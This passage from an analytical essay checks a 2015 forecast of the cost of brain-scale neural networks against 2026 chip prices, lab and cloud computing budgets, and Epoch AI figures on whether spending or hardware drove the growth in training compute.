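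The power needed has fallen further than the price. A top gaming card of 2015 drew about 250 watts, so 100,000 of them would have used 25 megawatts, while 222 B300s use about 240 kilowatts. It is also much easier to make so few chips work together efficiently.

A fall from $100 million to $18 million in 11 years means that computing per dollar grew only about 17% a year, far below the usual estimates. Cannell's price was for cheap gaming cards, while the $79,000 price is for a chip in a working data-centre rack and includes a large profit for NVIDIA. He also assumed one operation per synapse update instead of the usual two, which made the 2015 machine look twice as capable.

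His network had only a tenth as many synapses as the low count for the brain. Running 100 copies of a network with 10¹⁴ synapses at 100 updates a second would take about 2,200 B300s, which would cost $176 million. Together they would have 640 terabytes of memory, more than enough for the weights even at 16 bits. Before adjusting for inflation, this full-sized machine would cost somewhat more than the sum Cannell and his reader had in mind.

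Large organisations passed Cannell's target for computing power some time ago. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s at 41% utilisation, the chips did about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, 33 times as many as his machine would need. He was right that one organisation would soon be able to afford this much hardware.

The companies used it differently from how Cannell expected. He imagined networks close to the brain in size, learning over about ten years of simulated life. Meta's network was far smaller than the brain, but training it took as many operations as a brain performs in dozens of lifetimes, at Carlsmith's central rate. Cannell later said that a lack of knowledge about algorithms was holding the field back, and that about 1,000 GPUs would be enough to train a brain-sized network if researchers fully understood the brain.

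### Failed experiments

Cannell's estimate of $100 billion for research assumed a million trial designs. He based the number of designs on image recognition, where he guessed that about 100 researchers had each tested ten designs a year for 40 years. That made 40,000 designs between the first simple networks and the successful ones of 2015. He then multiplied by roughly 20 because he expected a whole mind to be harder to build.

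At current rents, the same search would cost about $14 billion for his smaller network, with a trillion synapses updating ten times a second. Simulating ten years of life for each candidate takes about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations and costs $14,000. An organisation that owned its chips could run the whole search for about $5 billion. For his larger network, with 10 trillion synapses updating 100 times a second, each candidate would cost $1.4 million and the whole search $1.4 trillion.

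If B had doubled every year, as Cannell expected, the smaller search would now cost about $50 million, even on 2015 hardware. Its cost actually fell from $100 billion to $14 billion, and chips contributed more to that fall than software of that kind did.

Cannell noted that researchers usually try risky methods on small networks first, and he expected this to continue. If only one candidate in a hundred needed a full-sized test and the others cost very little, the larger search would also cost about $14 billion. But some problems appear only in large networks, and an organisation can't know in advance how many full-sized attempts it will need.

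A more direct way to allow for experiments is to use OpenAI's 2024 figures, when about 90% of its research computing went to work other than final runs. If a brain-scale project did the same, its total cost would be ten times that of its final run. The cheapest sparse network would cost $2.7 billion instead of $270 million, and the dense network trained on as much text as Llama 3 would cost $210 billion. The multiple would probably be lower for a project with an unusually large final run, because the smaller experiments would not have to grow in proportion.

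### Who could pay

Universities and start-ups vary too much to have a typical budget, so the table uses round numbers for them. For the laboratory, it uses Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. For the cloud company, it uses the average 2026 budget of the four largest cloud companies. The first three organisations rent B300s at $7.19 an hour, while the cloud company buys its own and uses them 85% of the time for five years.

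| Organisation | Money | Operations it buys | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | $1 million | 4.5 × 10²³ | half a lifetime of brain operations |
| Start-up | $100 million | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | slightly more than the largest Llama 3 run |
| Leading laboratory | $5.93 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | nearly six sparse networks with 5% active |
| Cloud company | $175 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 28 dense networks on as much text as Llama 3 |

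A university group with $1 million could buy one server with eight B300s. The server would hold about 4.6 trillion parameters at 4 bits, a twentieth of the low estimate for the brain. The group could also use the money to rent 175 chips, enough for a full-sized network, for about a month. It would have to get the trained weights from somebody else, and nobody has released a network that large.

A start-up with $100 million could rent those chips for nine years, but at the same prices it could not afford to train even the cheapest network in the training table. It could afford that run if it got chips at close to the owner's cost, but it would have almost nothing left for staff or failed experiments.

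A leading laboratory could afford the sparse networks. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers, according to its IPO filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free users cost at most $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use of its models. The sparse network with 1% of its parameters active would cost less than 5% of that sum, and the one with 5% active would cost about 18%.

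The dense network trained on as much text as Llama 3 is harder to afford. Its $21 billion price equals almost two years of Anthropic's spending on research computing at the early 2026 rate. The owner's cost of $8 billion equals about eight months of that spending. OpenAI spends more than it takes in, and its cash outflow could reach $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than earlier forecasts, according to a report by The Information cited in Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026).

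Anthropic has also signed contracts for much more computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. At the current rent for a B300, that would pay for nearly five of the dense runs each year. It is also more than twice the company's yearly revenue at the pace of mid-2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about $450 billion of its cloud agreements, which run for seven to ten years.

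A cloud company could do the same run on chips it owns. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, an average of $175 billion each, according to the news site Parameter. At $79,000 per chip, $175 billion would buy 2.2 million B300s, enough to finish the run in 55 days at 40% utilisation. But part of the money pays for land, buildings and other equipment, and the companies need most of their chips for customers. Google and Amazon can reduce their computing costs by using chips they design themselves.

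None of these organisations could train the dense network on 20 tokens per parameter. With 2.2 million B300s, a cloud company would need about 19 years, and the chips would wear out or become obsolete long before the training finished.

### How much growth came from spending

The training runs that companies can afford have grown mainly because they spend more. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending therefore rose 16-fold while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold:

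growth in computing bought = 16 (spending) × 2.5 (performance per dollar) ≈ 40

Over the whole period, the computing power that buyers added each quarter grew by a factor of about 3.8 a year, while spending grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling equally, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. It projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The computation used in the largest runs grew by a factor of four to five a year, so higher spending explains somewhat more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Faster chips, shorter number formats and higher utilisation account for the rest.

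Anthropic's computing bill has grown even faster. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) reports that computing cost the company nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion, which helped pay for the increase. Most of the $80.7 billion loss came from non-cash accounting adjustments, and the operating loss was $693 million.

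If spending on the largest training runs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from $1 billion, and performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, a company could afford to train the dense network on 20 tokens per parameter in about six years. The run would then cost about $225 billion, more than the average cloud company planned to spend on all its AI infrastructure in 2026. If spending stayed at $1 billion, it would take about 20 years for chips to become cheap enough.

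Spending may not keep growing that fast, because companies now borrow much of the money. Világgazdaság reports that AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026. It also reports that over three months, the extra interest lenders demand for risk rose by 5.6 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, and by 1.8 points for Oracle. If spending stopped growing, the computing power that buyers add each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year instead of almost fourfold.
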